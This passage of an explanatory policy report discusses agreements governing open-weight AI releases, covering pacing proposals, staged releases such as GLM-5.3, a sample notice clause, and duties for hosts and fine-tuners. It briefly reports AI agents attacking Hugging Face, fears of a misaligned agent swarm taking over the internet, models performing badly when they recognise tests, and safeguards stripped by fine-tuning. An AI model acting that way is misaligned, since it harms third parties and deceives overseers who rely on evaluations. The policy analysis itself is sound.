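The argument about foreign competition partly conflicts with the argument against concentrated power. Zuckerberg wants to spread AI among individuals, but he also wants America to lead and supports continued limits on chip exports. Tang's view of openness makes more sense for people outside the United States, who have the most to lose if American companies control the best models. But access to Chinese models may not be secure either. Popa notes that Tang wrote his memo shortly after Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced open models. If Beijing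 imposed those limits, foreign users who had moved to Chinese models might lose access to later versions, though they would keep the weights they already had.

### Commercial interests

Many of the letter's signatories would profit from the policies they recommend. Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of open models could increase Nvidia's chip sales. Companies that rent out computing power or build products on other people's models also gain from cheap weights. OpenAI and Google could support openness in principle without publishing their best models.

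Supporters of the letter make the same complaint about Anthropic. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, wrote that it was reluctant because open weights compete with its business. The White House has also accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distillation, meaning that it trained the model on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Both sides have money at stake, so their motives give little reason to accept or reject either argument. It helps the signatories' case that some people without an obvious stake agree with them. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that says it has worked to destroy Meta's business model, called Zuckerberg's essay self-serving but agreed with him that open-source AI is vital to prevent oligarchs from controlling everything.

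### What the view implies for agreements

On this view, limiting openness reduces safety in some ways. Before asking developers to delay or withhold weights, negotiators would have to consider the defenders who could not run the model, the researchers who could not study it and the customers left dependent on fewer companies. They could still decide that a model was too dangerous to publish, but they would have to recognize that keeping it closed also carries risks.

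Supporters of open weights are also likely to be suspicious of agreements drafted by closed developers. Closed developers can keep promises to monitor users or withdraw a faulty model relatively easily, while a developer that publishes weights cannot keep them at all. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Sacks has warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable where an agreement requires control after release, but weaker where it requires a test before release, because both kinds of developer can complete one. It is weaker still if less capable models are exempt, as they would be under the industry proposals Amodei praises.

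Zuckerberg is willing to accept some common rules. Besides early government access to checkpoints, he wants leading developers to help secure critical infrastructure. He also says that Meta's independent directors will approve its safety criteria and review whether each release meets them, and he suggests that an industry-wide version would be useful. His fear of companies hoarding powerful models could also justify a promise by developers not to keep their best systems for their own use indefinitely, which would demand more of closed developers than of open ones.

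The hardest term to agree on would be how long defenders get before developers release the weights. Zuckerberg gives no minimum and prefers to decide case by case, depending partly on how far ahead American developers are.

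## The view that the most dangerous weights must stay closed

Zuckerberg would give defenders a head start before developers publish a powerful model. Others think no realistic head start is long enough for some abilities, so developers should not publish the weights of models with those abilities at all.

People who hold this view point out that every safeguard a company applies after launch depends on control of the weights. Losing that control hardly matters for a modest model, because a mistake does little damage. As models become more capable, the possible damage grows, but the developer of a published model still has no way to limit it. They conclude that above some level of ability, a developer cannot both publish a model's weights and keep to the agreement. Publishing the weights also weakens the other signatories' safeguards, since a customer they turn away can download the published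 model instead.

The blogger thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can deal with catastrophic risks while also letting people upload any open model they like, regardless of what the authorities decide.

### Why Amodei rejects a general ban

Amodei's position is more conditional. In his July statement for Anthropic, he wrote that open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones, partly because released weights "cannot be withdrawn". But he also called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses and researchers.

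He is most afraid that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military dominance or repression. The most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services, and a ban on open weights would not affect it. He therefore asks for three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and testing every sufficiently capable model before release.

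Amodei wants those tests to determine whether a particular open model is too dangerous. He acknowledges that developers may find ways to reduce the risk, and mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open weights safer. His position therefore seems to rule out publishing a model's weights only if the model has a dangerous ability that its developer cannot remove or contain beforehand.

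As with the Seoul promise, though, testers could approve a model as a hosted service and reject the same weights as a download. Anthropic would lose nothing, but a developer whose business depends on publishing its best model would face something much like a ban once its models became capable enough.

### What the power to withdraw is worth

Suppose a flaw causes ten serious incidents a month from the day a model launches. If a closed developer notices the flaw and withdraws the model after one month, there are ten incidents. The developer of an open-weight model with the same flaw can't cut its use short, so if people take 24 months to move on to newer models, the flaw causes 240.

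The comparison depends heavily on the assumptions. All the figures below are invented too.

| Case | Incidents, closed model | Incidents, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model withdrawn after 1 month, open model in use for 24 | 10 | 240 |
| Closed developer takes 12 months to notice and withdraw | 120 | 240 |
| Nobody notices the flaw | 240 | 240 |
| After 1 month, a repair prevents four-fifths of the open model's incidents | 10 | 56 |
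| One-in-ten chance that a thief publishes the closed weights at launch | 33 on average | 240 |

Slow detection matters most, because the power to withdraw a model does not help until someone notices the fault. Outsiders may notice faults sooner in a model they can study freely. A repair helps this much only if most of the incidents are accidents. If attackers cause most of them, the open model's total will stay close to 240.

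Theft accounts for 24 of the 33 incidents in the last row, which suggests that a closed developer should worry a great deal about security. The programmer antirez goes further, arguing that "the real risk is leaks, not releases". He points out that closed weights are only a few terabytes of data, which one person with access and bad intentions could leak. But publishing has the same effect as a leak that is certain to happen, so the danger of leaks is not a reason to publish. His point about timing is better. Companies release open models after testing, and after similarly capable models have been available through an API for some time, so an attacker gains less from the weights.

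The argument also applies to rare disasters. If a model has a one per cent chance each month of contributing to a disaster, the risk over 24 months is about 21 per cent. Withdrawal does not help if the disaster happens in the first few weeks.

These figures leave out what users lose when a company withdraws a useful model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's customers went without Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks after the US government's order in June 2026. Anthropic then restored access. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found similar capabilities in the model. Both companies could reverse these decisions, and neither would have had these options if it had published the weights.

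### The letter and the essay on pacing

Two proposals from 2026 would slow the development of the most capable models, whether or not anyone publishes them.

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a short letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Five days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 in *Open letters about AI development* and named Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The signatories worried that AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress while companies are under intense pressure to compete. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing such work. They did not yet ask for a slowdown, but wrote that society "may need the option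 to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down. He wrote that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. In his view, an extra year or two would give researchers time to learn from current models how to make later ones safer.

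His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* adds that the second step includes an antitrust waiver so that competitors may agree on limits, and that possible agreements with China range from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this step lets others check what the company does but does not slow it down.

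On 30 November, Amodei outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to passages quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), it could let the government block releases that pose an unacceptable risk. It could also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve its future models.

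### What a developer that publishes weights could accept

Embedded evaluators would be the easiest term to accept. Anthropic has such an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

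An open-weight developer could offer the same access, because much of this work concerns training and internal use, when the developer still has sole control of the model. It would have less reason to withhold the model's architecture, which Anthropic keeps off limits to METR, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see how it is built. Training data and methods could still cause disputes. CNA's account includes a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies still do not give evaluators the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

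An open-weight developer, though, would have to promise to keep the weights closed until the evaluators had reported. A government veto over releases would also work only if the weights stayed closed until then.

A developer that publishes weights could also observe a waiting period, but it would have to delay publication until the period ended. If it published on the first day, everyone else could immediately use the model for AI research. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and he recommends a longer wait.

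Limits on the pace of the leading models might benefit open-weight developers. In a post on X in August, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's preferred version would slow the very best models without constraining those catching up, which would help challengers, "including open-weights". The exemption would presumably end once an open-weight developer reached the frontier. Someone would have to decide when that had happened, but Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. In the meantime, the developer could use the slowdown to catch up and then publish a model with abilities that the leaders had agreed to hold back.

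### Who gains from the rule

A rule against publishing the most capable weights would protect Anthropic from cheap competition. The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns conflict with his self-interest, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. He also criticises the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because supervisors get their influence from the government's power to impose serious penalties on a bank, and METR has no such backing.

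In his August post, Amodei responded to similar criticism by saying that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow leading companies and favour smaller ones. He cited SB 53, a California safety law that exempts developers below a $500 million threshold. This is a good answer for start-ups and universities, but it does not help the competitors that closed companies have most reason to fear, such as Meta, Alibaba or a well-funded newcomer whose open models reach the frontier.

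Commercial interest does not fully explain Anthropic's position. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI depend on the same closed business model, yet both signed the July letter defending open weights. Anthropic has also accepted some disadvantage by delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), though Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

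A rule of this kind would be easier to trust if no competitor decided which models were too dangerous. Amodei proposes that government agencies, or outside testers they license, make that decision.

### Incidents at closed developers

OpenAI, a closed developer, was responsible for the incident that alarmed Amodei, and he acknowledges similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. Keeping the weights private did not protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI itself was running the agents.

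This is a good objection to a rule that covers only publication. A dangerous model can do harm before its developer offers it to anyone, so an agreement also has to cover training and internal use. Amodei's proposals cover both. Evaluators would examine training as well as finished models, and the government could block internal use. But the incident does not show that publishing the weights would have been safer. OpenAI could at least switch off its own agents. If the weights had been public, anyone could have run the same agents, including people who wanted them to attack.

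The incidents raise doubts about whether closed developers will use the control they have. Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks because its Astra model was so good at hacking. Testers then told the company they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The ability to withdraw a model improves safety only if the developer would use it.

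### Developers who would publish anyway

Closed developers already find it hard to restrain themselves while rivals go ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus among them that no company can risk slowing down alone. Rodriguez notes that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. The difficulty is greater with open weights, because a single developer outside the agreement can make a dangerous ability permanently available to everyone.

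Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China against biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. Until then, he relies on chip controls and action against distillation to hold back developers outside the reach of American law. These measures may make cooperation harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's September plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. President Trump also rejected a slowdown. The New Indian Express cites a mathematical model of a two-country race in which the country behind stops racing if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it has fewer chips.

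Keeping weights closed still has some value when other developers refuse to do the same. If a rival in the invented example publishes an equally dangerous model after six months, a developer that kept its own weights closed will have prevented 50 incidents and given defenders six months to prepare.

A promise not to publish certain weights is also easier to check than a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test ban treaty covered only nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance, and that a data centre training its own successor looks like any other from outside. Everyone can see when a developer publishes weights, and anyone with the hardware can test whether the model exceeds an agreed threshold. The other signatories would learn of a breach quickly but could not reverse it.

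## The view that agreements should bind open developers before release

Some people want agreements to bind open-weight developers before release, rather than allow free publication or permanently ban publishing the most dangerous weights. They point out that, until it publishes the weights, an open-weight developer has as much control over its model as a closed developer does. An agreement can therefore require notice, tests and a delay before publication, but not monitoring or withdrawal afterwards.

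On this view, a refusal to publish can be temporary. A model that is too dangerous to publish in March may be acceptable in September if defenders have repaired their systems by then, though waiting helps less against biological weapons than against hacking.

### How Zhipu and Concordia AI would judge a release

Tse and colleagues have written the most detailed version of this approach. Their framework covers only open-weight models near the frontier. It uses two kinds of warning from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab: red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early signs that a developer needs stronger safeguards. Tse and colleagues assess the danger of a release on four dimensions.

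The deployment environment is where and how people run the model. A hospital, a bank and a hobbyist can all run the same weights, and the developer can't impose the same rules on them.

A threat source is anyone or anything that might cause harm. Tse and colleagues describe four levels of user: ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools, skilled programmers with one machine, professional engineering teams, and organisations with resources like the developer's own. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download, so a developer cannot dismiss an attack just because few people could prepare it.

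Enabling capability is what a model can do without safeguards. For an open-weight model, evaluators need to estimate the greatest capability that a well-resourced group could give it through further training.

Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. It depends partly on whether companies that make DNA check their orders and on how good computer security is. Publishing weights can improve resilience, but only if defenders adapt faster than attackers do.

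A release crosses the threshold when the settings, the possible attackers and the model's abilities together create more danger than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement and give no formula. Without one, society's resilience is awkward to use in an agreement, because it differs between countries and a published model reaches all of them at once. A model might be safe enough for well-defended banks and still threaten a ministry that runs old computers, so signatories would have to decide whose defences to consider when judging a release.

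### Lower thresholds and marginal risk

On a hypothetical test of hacking ability scored from 0 to 100, a closed developer might add safeguards when its model scores 60, because its filters and account checks would prevent some misuse. An open-weight developer might have to act at 45, because it loses those protections when it publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues would let these thresholds rise over time if outsiders helped find and reduce the threats.

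An agreement would have to specify whether its threshold applies to the score of the model as released or of a copy that testers have trained to be as dangerous as possible. Tse and colleagues apply the lower threshold to the model as released. The trained copy's score already includes much of the danger from tampering, so also lowering the threshold to account for tampering would count that danger twice.

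Developers would then estimate marginal risk by comparing their model with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit. One that matches them would need standard tests and shared safety guidance, and one well below them would need only simplified checks. This comparison can understate the risk if only vetted organisations can use the best closed model, because an open-weight model of equal ability would give most people capabilities they didn't have before.

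Two further rules address gradual change. A developer should test again after a material change, such as new training methods or tools. It should also periodically review its releases together, because several small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

The result puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Meaning | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions with the safeguards removed | Publishes the weights with documentation, and follows reports of how people use them |
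| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosts | Restricts access or widens it in stages, for example through its own service, while it evaluates whether to publish |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

The yellow zone differs most from the rules for closed models, because a developer can't enforce identity checks and filters after publishing the weights. In practice, a developer can publish a model without restrictions only if it is in the green zone, and has to wait if it is in the yellow zone. If a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, the developer has to rely on hosts and others to limit the damage.

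The framework omits loss of human control from its list of risks because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Signatories who worry mainly about AI agents escaping their operators would want to add it.

### Two plans for staged release

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models would remain freely downloadable. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, only approved researchers could download it, much as only approved researchers can use medical databases such as UK Biobank. Others could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a closed environment, without receiving the weights. Government AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds and testing methods. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future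 models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

If approved researchers can download a model, one careless or dishonest recipient could make it public, a risk that sandboxes mostly avoid. An agreement should therefore probably treat such a download as close to publication.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes releasing a single model in stages. The company, which publishes the Inkling models, would first let defenders use a model through an API to find and repair weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then train it further on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers could study its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. Throughout these stages, the company could cut off users and would learn about misuse while it still controlled the model. The company also sells Tinker, a service suited to the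 middle stages that lets customers train models without holding the weights.

Özcan and colleagues want common standards, because one company can now publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Thinking Machines would instead make its own release decisions, and it has not yet specified what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would stop a release.

The company's release of Inkling shows what a developer can do before releasing a model. Four outside organisations each tested Inkling for a different kind of danger. FAR.AI, for instance, looked at hacking and at biological and chemical weapons. The company also ran a worst-case fine-tuning test, training copies to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. Inkling was a fairly easy case because it was not at the frontier and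 people could already download models at least as capable.

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation conditions the paper proposes, and most met none.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. It attributed the delay to the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which works with Zhipu, as saying that, to his knowledge,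 no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

Accounts of who got access first differ slightly. Tse and colleagues write that vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings before Zhipu offered wider access and an API, and that the weights came last. But SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* cites a Zhipu launch post that offered initial access through the company's API and coding products. Subscriptions started at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Both accounts could be right if the partners started earlier, or if Zhipu reserved only some functions for them. The Standard reports that Zhipu planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. But the company acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the published weights.

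The partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Working with Zhipu, they used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, which gave the software's owners a chance to repair it before the weights came out. However, the count shows how useful the model is to defenders, not what an attacker could do after removing the safeguards.

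Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 after about two weeks of safety work, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. It had already published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. The larger model's card, *GLM-5.3*, reports many scores for coding and hacking but no results from the safety evaluation. The card also illustrates why a developer should test again after new training. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, but Zhipu writes that the new model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

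Some outside findings came too late to affect the decision. The security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of the attacks in its tests, and Anthropic found that fairly simple techniques could get around the safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. If Zhipu had received these findings in August, it could have waited longer.

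| Step | Who could check it | What outsiders could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu announces a delay | Anyone | What Zhipu did during the wait |
| Security partners test the model | Zhipu and its partners | The terms of access and any findings about misuse |
| Customers use Zhipu's service | Any customer | What the model could do after further training |
| Zhipu evaluates and strengthens the safeguards | Zhipu and anyone it chose to show | The results and the standard for passing |
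| Zhipu publishes the weights | Anyone with the hardware | Whether they match the version that the partners tested |

Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of their approach, but they completed the framework afterwards and do not say which zone the model was in. The case therefore shows that a commercial open-weight developer will accept a short delay, but not whether one would obey a threshold that prohibited publication.

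### A sample clause

Özcan and colleagues complain that outsiders cannot verify whether developers follow their safety frameworks. A clause could reduce that problem by giving someone other than the developer a record of each step. The version below, including its time limits, is only an illustration. It assumes that signatories have set up a small office to run the agreement.

1. Notice: At least 45 days before publishing the weights of a covered model, the developer notifies the office and submits a digital fingerprint of the file. A model is covered if it comes close to or exceeds the best open-weight model on any agreed test of dangerous ability. Smaller versions need their own notice if they meet the same condition.
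2. Outside test: The office chooses a tester with no financial ties to the developer. For 30 days, the tester has full access to the model on the developer's machines, including permission to remove safeguards and train a copy towards harmful abilities.
3. Delay: The developer keeps the weights closed until the 45 days have passed and the tester has found the model below the agreed threshold. If the developer changes the model, it submits a new fingerprint and the tester repeats the affected tests.
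4. Publication of results: The tester publishes its methods and conclusions before the weights come out. It may withhold details that would help an attacker. The developer may correct errors but may not veto the conclusions.

A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. Anyone could use the fingerprint to confirm that the developer had published the version the tester examined. This check matters because developers often keep training a model during a preview, as Mistral did with Large 4.

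If Zhipu had given notice on 14 August, it could not have published GLM-5.3 until 28 September, several weeks later than it did. Such a delay is a disadvantage when a rival may release a better model within weeks, although Zhipu could have kept selling access in the meantime. Most small developers would avoid the delay because their models would not be covered.

The office should be able to find qualified testers. American and British government institutes jointly evaluated Kimi K3 in July, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. But the following month, American officials excluded open-weight models from their voluntary testing scheme. Unless they change that policy, the office would need to rely on other governments or independent organisations.

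### Verifying a condition and enforcing it

Outsiders can verify a condition if they can find out whether the developer met it. They can enforce it if they can stop a breach or punish one heavily enough that the developer prefers to comply. A rule may have one property without the other. Anyone can see that a developer published after 20 days instead of 45, but a voluntary agreement may have no penalty for doing so. A contract could impose a large fine for hiding dangerous test results from the tester, but nobody could collect it without learning that the results existed.

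Most breaches of the sample clause would be easy to detect. The office would compare its records with the download page to see whether a developer had released weights without prior notice, released them early or failed to file a report. A mismatched fingerprint would reveal a substituted model. If a developer wrongly claimed its model was not covered, researchers could download the weights and run the agreed tests themselves.

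Other breaches would be harder to prove. A developer could leak its own weights and blame a thief. It could also train a model to perform badly when it recognised a test, and Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Testers might bring out hidden abilities by training the model themselves, but finding none would not prove that none existed.

After a developer releases the weights, no sanction can restore the delay it skipped. The office could ask hosts to remove the model, but many people may already have it. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 listed about 410,000 downloads in the previous month and 37 compressed versions. Casper and colleagues also say that hosts can struggle to identify and remove models that break their policies.

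The developer's licence does not help much either. IlSoftware.it reports that Zhipu requires certain large companies that sell access to GLM-5.3 to pass its security review. Other signatories cannot use that condition against Zhipu, because it binds only those companies.

The remaining sanctions would have to affect the developer's money or its future releases. Each signatory could pay a deposit when it joins and lose it if it publishes early, which would avoid the need to collect a fine from a company abroad. Signatories could also exclude an offender from shared warnings about security flaws, or require a longer notice period for its next model. These penalties would matter to a company that expects to keep publishing and wants business customers to trust it, but they would do little to deter one that was about to close or whose government would reward it for publishing anyway.

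## The view that duties should pass to hosts, inference providers and fine-tuners

Taking a developer's deposit may punish it for publishing a model too early, but the developer still can't control what happens to the model afterward. Some people therefore want hosts, inference providers and fine-tuners to take over the duties that the developer can no longer perform, since they can control some of what happens. A host decides whether to keep offering the model file, an inference provider decides who may use the model on its machines, and a fine-tuner decides whether to keep the model's safeguards.

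Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and campaigners, has published two documents along these lines. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) calls for spreading responsibility for open models across several actors, because the models' development and use are so decentralised. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) identified those actors in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, after a workshop with GitHub, a code-sharing site. They list 15 measures for preventing, detecting and responding to harm, and suggest who should carry out each.

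### Who can do what

A model's value chain is everyone involved in making it and getting it to users, from the companies that supply chips, cloud computing and training data to app stores, social networks and the users themselves. Srikumar and colleagues take the example of AI-generated sexual images of real people, made without their consent, to show how duties could be divided along the chain. The developer can screen its training data, and a downstream modifier can add filters. A host can remove models built to make such images, an application developer can let victims report them, and a social network can limit their spread.

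The table applies this approach to the duties that matter most after publication. Srikumar and colleagues group inference providers with application developers, but the table lists them separately because one inference provider may serve many applications.

| Duty | Host | Inference provider | Downstream modifier | Application developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove listings | Yes | Can stop running the model | Only its own versions | Can switch to another model |
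| Gate downloads | Yes, but recipients can pass the file on | Not needed, since customers never get the file | Only for its own versions | Not needed |
| Check customers | Only people with accounts | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Monitor use | Only if it also runs models | Yes | Only if it also runs the model | Yes, within its application |
| Report incidents | Yes, mostly from complaints | Yes, from its own records | Only if users tell it | Yes |
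| Document changes | Can require this from uploaders | Can state which version it runs | Yes | Can state which model it uses |

A host can warn or suspend people who upload harmful models, or hide those models from search results. It has less influence over people who download the models, because it can suspend only people with accounts. It could also review a model's documentation before accepting the upload. Srikumar and colleagues worry that such reviews would hinder the frequent small revisions programmers make, and might turn a neutral platform into a publisher. Reviewing millions of models would also be impractical, so a workable rule would probably cover only those near the frontier and their most popular derivatives.

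Removing a listing also leaves copies elsewhere. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted about 2.4 redistributed copies for each original model with its safeguards removed. Many people made the originals, but a few accounts published most of the copies, often in compressed form. A host would therefore reduce the supply more by dealing with those accounts than by pursuing the original makers one at a time.

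Inference providers have almost the same powers over their service as a closed developer, but a customer refused by one provider can try another. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), published with the model in October 2026, named seven services that already offered it. If only four of them checked their customers, the other three would attract the people who had failed the checks. Strict filters would also repeat a problem Hugging Face had in July, when the safeguards on commercial services blocked its own investigators.

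A modifier knows what it changed and can tell others. It should also retest the model, because Tse and colleagues report that even harmless training data can weaken safeguards. This duty works better for careless modifiers than for malicious ones. Srikumar and colleagues similarly say that product-safety rules can reduce reckless use, but that deliberate misuse may require public defences such as security at biological laboratories.

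Dividing duties also makes them easier to neglect. A host may assume that the developer tested a model, while the developer assumes that applications will add filters. Hosts and inference providers can't judge how dangerous a new model is without test results, and usually only the original developer has them on the day of release. So even on this view, the developer has to test the model and share the results.

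### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act already places some duties on those who modify models. A provider of a general-purpose model must document it, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that can spread through the products built on a model. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice for developers stresses safeguards before release because misuse of open weights is hard to monitor.

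The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that a company can be a provider even if it gives the model away. If that company trains the model further, the result counts as the same model and the company keeps the same duties. If someone else modifies the model, they become a provider if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields. The Commission assumes a change is significant when it uses more than one third of the computing that went into training the original. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission describes these cases as exceptional and expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold.

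Meta used about 3.8×10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, according to a LessWrong post, *The Open-Weight Paradox*. A modifier would therefore have to use more than a third of that, about 1.27×10²⁵ operations, to become a provider. This is more than the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk in a new model.

If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models. For a modifier of Llama, the threshold would be about 3.3×10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of the one based on the real figure. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore make the rules apply to modifiers who use less compute.

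A modifier that crosses the threshold for an ordinary model must document only its own changes. If the model carries systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for systemic-risk models and must notify the Commission, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains.

This rule probably misses the modifiers who matter most for misuse. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text. If someone removed Llama's safeguards by training all 405 billion weights on ten million tokens, that would take about 2.4×10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/500,000 of the threshold. The threshold spares small businesses from paperwork, which is a reasonable aim, but an agreement about dangerous abilities would need a different trigger. The agreement could, for example, require a new test whenever a modifier publishes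 a version of a near-frontier model that refuses far fewer harmful requests than the original.

### How far use restrictions travel

Developers can also try to bind modifiers through a licence that forbids harmful uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to keep the restriction. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that restriction remains visible.

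Xu and colleagues collected the records of 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified about 1.03 million links between a model and one derived from it. They then used a program to search the licence texts for restrictions on harmful use. In a test on 200 licences labelled by a person and a language model, 96 per cent of the licences the program flagged were restrictive, and it flagged 91 per cent of the restrictive ones. The researchers traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with such restrictions, up to ten steps away. A fine-tuned version of Llama is one step from Llama, and a compressed copy of that version is two steps away.

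The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. On the fitted curve, about 59 per cent still showed it after one step, 35 per cent after two and 20 per cent after three. Llama, Mistral and Qwen derivatives followed broadly similar patterns.

Xu and colleagues also found that, for 38 per cent of models one step from the original, the public records were complete enough to show which terms applied. The share rose to over half at some later steps, then fell to 26 per cent at the sixth and 9 per cent at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because at least 80 per cent of models beyond it lack sufficient evidence. Missing licences caused most of the decline, though conflicting or ambiguous records also became more common.

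For comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, a library of Python software. They scored licences from 0 for permissive to 1 for strict rules on sharing code. Among packages that depended on strictly licensed ones, the average score fell to 0.53 after one step of dependency and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. They think restrictions last longer there because each package must list its dependencies in a form that software can read. The comparison is only suggestive, since rules about sharing code differ from bans on harmful use.

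The results come from one host at one time, and they measure whether a restriction is visible, not whether it still applies. A modifier that deletes a licence may still be legally bound by it, but someone who finds the modified model five steps later may have no way of knowing that.

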